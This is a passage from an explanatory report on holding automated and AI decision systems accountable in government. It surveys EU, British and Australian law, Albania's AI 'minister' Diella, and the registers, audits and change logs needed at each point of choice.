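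| Consequences of mistakes | Moderate | Severe | Moderate in calm times, severe in a crisis |

AI is fairly well suited to setting interest rates in calm times, when the task resembles forecasting. But in a month like March 2020, the task is more like responding to market turmoil, where data is scarce and mistakes do the most damage. Anyone who delegated only the decisions made in calm times would have to specify in advance who decides when those times have ended.

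Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that limiting AI to advice would keep people in charge. Officials come to trust a system that has often been right, and it may offer them only one sensible option and a disastrous one. Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that an AI's mistakes could spread further than a person's. Among an authority's many human supervisors, perhaps one makes a given mistake and can be retrained or dismissed, but if the authority uses a single AI system for every decision, the same mistake could recur throughout its work. Using several systems would reduce that danger, but somebody would have to decide which to follow when they conflict.

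Appeals also become harder. When a bank challenges a human supervisor's decision, a court can compare the supervisor's reasoning with the authority's guidelines. The court can't do this with a learned model, because the guidelines and the individual decision are not separate. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing such systems on standard tasks and imaginary crises before they are used, and a parliament could then question officials about the results.

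### European Union law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When the basis is a contract or consent, people can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human look at the case.

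For years this right was weaker when one company produced a score and another used it to make a decision. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. If the lender had then said that a member of staff made the decision, Article 22 would have applied to neither company. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

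In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied, whereas Houston's teachers had no comparable right. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

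These rulings cover the algorithm's output and decisions to override it, and they let individuals see the inputs and parts of the formula used in their own case. That can be enough to expose a bad method. A person who had learned that Robodebt divided yearly income by 26 could have spotted the mistake at once. But each person has to ask, and learns about the system's goal or later changes to it only if these affected their own result.

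In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. The proposal was one half of a package, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted that the two halves had diverged sharply by June, since negotiators had provisionally agreed on only the AI half in May.

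#### The AI Act's missing years

The AI half of the Digital Omnibus is now law. It amended the AI Act, which imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for exam scoring and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Developers must document the main design choices in these systems, including what the systems optimise for, and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them, a requirement that survived the amendment, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

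These duties therefore cover more of the points of choice than Article 22 does, including the inputs, formula, code and override. They also require a record of the goal, which the authorities see but the public mostly does not. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

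Systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if someone significantly changes their design. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted critics who expected companies to rush risky systems to market before then. Soares reported, before the amendment passed, that systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by the end of 2030 in any case. The exemption also gives a private owner a reason to leave a flawed system alone, because a major repair would bring it under the Act.

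The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would not cover Robodebt's averaging or the Taylor rule. The Act also relies on human overseers, and most of the evidence in Green's review suggests that they do the job poorly.

### Britain and Australia

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely reversed it. Organisations may now make important decisions by computer alone on most of the usual legal grounds, and the stricter rules survive mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about such decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and have a person review the case on request. People can therefore challenge the output and ask a human to override it, but only by objecting after the decision has been made. These safeguards apply only if no human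 had "meaningful involvement" in the decision, so an agency could try to avoid them by having a caseworker spend two minutes on each file. Ministers can issue regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

An Australian court considered whether an automated letter counted as a decision. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich that paying about A$839,000 by the end of January would clear his debt, including interest. He took out a bank loan and paid. The office later demanded the interest, explaining that an official had produced the letter from a template without considering whether to waive the interest. In 2018 two of three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and nobody had gone through one. The third, Judge Kerr, argued that the law had to adapt to the way agencies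 now work.

The Pintarich ruling does not cover any of the seven points of choice. It could even put a computer's output beyond review, because a court may struggle to overturn a decision that nobody made. Some Australian laws avoid this by treating a computer's decision as the decision of a senior official. For social security, the secretary of the department is responsible for these decisions, so people have someone to appeal against, although the secretary may know nothing about the code.

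The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, offer a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. These measures would open the formula and the code to outside scrutiny, whereas the other laws mostly leave them to the agency. The government accepted the proposals at least in principle, and in late 2024 it consulted on a general law on automated decisions.

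From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations covered by Australia's privacy law, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions the programs make or help to make. An agency might comply by stating that it uses tax records to calculate debts, without revealing that it averages the income shown in those records.

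None of these laws would help a homeowner whose mortgage became more expensive because of a badly chosen neutral rate. They protect individuals whose own data or case a system handles, and an interest rate applies to everybody. Central banks' accountability still depends on parliaments.

### Albania's machine minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would clean up government purchasing. DW quoted him as promising that public tenders "will be 100% incorruptible". The argument is that nobody can bribe a program or threaten its family.

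Suppose a program picks the winner of a tender by a published formula that combines price and quality, each scored out of 100. The cheapest bid gets 100 for price and the others get proportionally less.

| | Bid | Price score | Quality score | Total, price counts 50 percent | Total, price counts 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €10 million | 80 | 90 | 85 | 83 |
| Firm B | €8 million | 100 | 60 | 80 | 88 |

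An official who expects these bids can choose the winner by setting the weight on price above or below 60 percent, and the program would then apply that weight correctly. An official could also write a requirement that only one firm meets, or leak a rival's price. Automating the final comparison removes one opportunity for corruption but leaves the earlier ones.

#### Who is legally responsible

The president's decrees that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave Diella part of his speaking time in parliament because of this responsibility. Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages, and it rejected their request on 8 October 2026.

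The court's reasons, published on 9 November, describe Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The decrees had not made it a member of the government. Responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power, and technology is no excuse for avoiding it. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) adds that the court did not examine the substance of the complaint because it held that the decrees addressed one person and laid down no general rule that it could review. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility.

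Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), published before the ruling, reported that nobody had named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This is compatible with the decrees. Rama answers for the system's existence, and under the court's reasoning, the officials with legal power over a tender would answer for its result. An official who signs whatever Diella recommends could become the moral crumple zone.

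The Albanian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, found that Albania's rules give technical guidance on AI but set no clear legal duties and provide no mechanisms for oversight or liability. The court's principle is therefore clearer than the procedures for applying it.

#### The agency behind it

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and runs it. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people in a case about the agency, including its director and deputy director. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), a court had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million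 in assets by August 2026. Nobody had yet been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

The case shows that the people who would maintain a minister meant to be incorruptible, and could change its settings, face the same temptations as the officials it would replace. It does not show that anyone has misused Diella. There is also no evidence yet that Diella reduces corruption, because it does not seem to have made any decisions. In a report cited by Vanguardia, the head of Albania's procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that staff had only just drafted its technical specifications.

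Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, for certain kinds of purchase. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama also said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, contrary to the original idea. That change would probably do more against corruption than either program, since rivals have a strong motive to look for a rigged weight.

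### Records, registers and audits

Most proposals for accountability depend on someone writing down a choice when they make it. A public register lists the algorithms a government uses, their purpose, the data they use and the office in charge. The Netherlands opened one in December 2022, and it holds hundreds of entries. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. A register includes only what agencies choose to report, and an entry may describe a tool without giving the threshold it uses.

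Compulsory audits have a similar weakness. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published one. The others may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision and lets employers judge whether theirs do.

A log of parameter changes would take little effort to keep. If an analyst at a central bank lowered the neutral rate in the Taylor rule, the entry would record the date, the analyst's name, the reason, and the effect on the interest rate. Such notes can help outsiders years later, as Colorado's did when Citron counted the state's incorrect rules.

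A sensitivity test shows how much the result changes under other reasonable choices. The Atlanta Fed's web tool lets users run one for the Taylor rule. Ofqual ran one on its cut-offs for small classes, but the public saw it only when students got their grades. If an agency publishes the results before the decision, critics can argue about the choice while it can still be changed.

In independent re-coding, separate teams program the same rule, as they did in the speeding experiment. This finds ambiguities well but can miss errors that the teams share. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs were highly reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Difficult parts of a problem mislead many people in the same way,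 so a benefits lawyer's list of test cases would still be useful.

Consultation has the most effect before anyone has paid for the software. Amsterdam asked a council of welfare recipients about a model that would flag benefit applications for investigation, and the council opposed it. The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023, found that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and abandoned it. It then let journalists examine the model and the results. The council did not stop the project, but the city's small-scale test and willingness to publish a failure spared thousands of later applicants from the model.

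The table sets out what such records would have to contain at each of the seven points of choice.

| Point of choice | Who usually decides | Record that should exist | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Legislature, minister or central bank | The aim, its weights or proxy, and the rejected alternatives | Parliament and voters |
| Inputs | Analysts and statistical staff | The source of each figure, the range of estimates, and the treatment of gaps and revisions | Outside statisticians and auditors |
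| Formula | Economists, modellers or a supplier | The formula or model version, the alternatives tested, and the sensitivity results | Researchers and professional societies |
| Code | Programmers and contractors | The code, the specification, the test cases, and how programmers read unclear clauses | Independent coders, specialist lawyers and courts |
| Output | Managers, regulators or ministers | The threshold, the reason for it, and how many people fall on each side | Parliamentary committees, ombudsmen and the people affected |
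| Override | Caseworkers, judges or committees | Each departure, the reason, and what happened afterwards | Supervisors and appeal courts |
| Revision | Whoever controls the rule or the software | A dated log of each change, its author, and its effect on results | Auditors, parliament and the people whom the rule governs |
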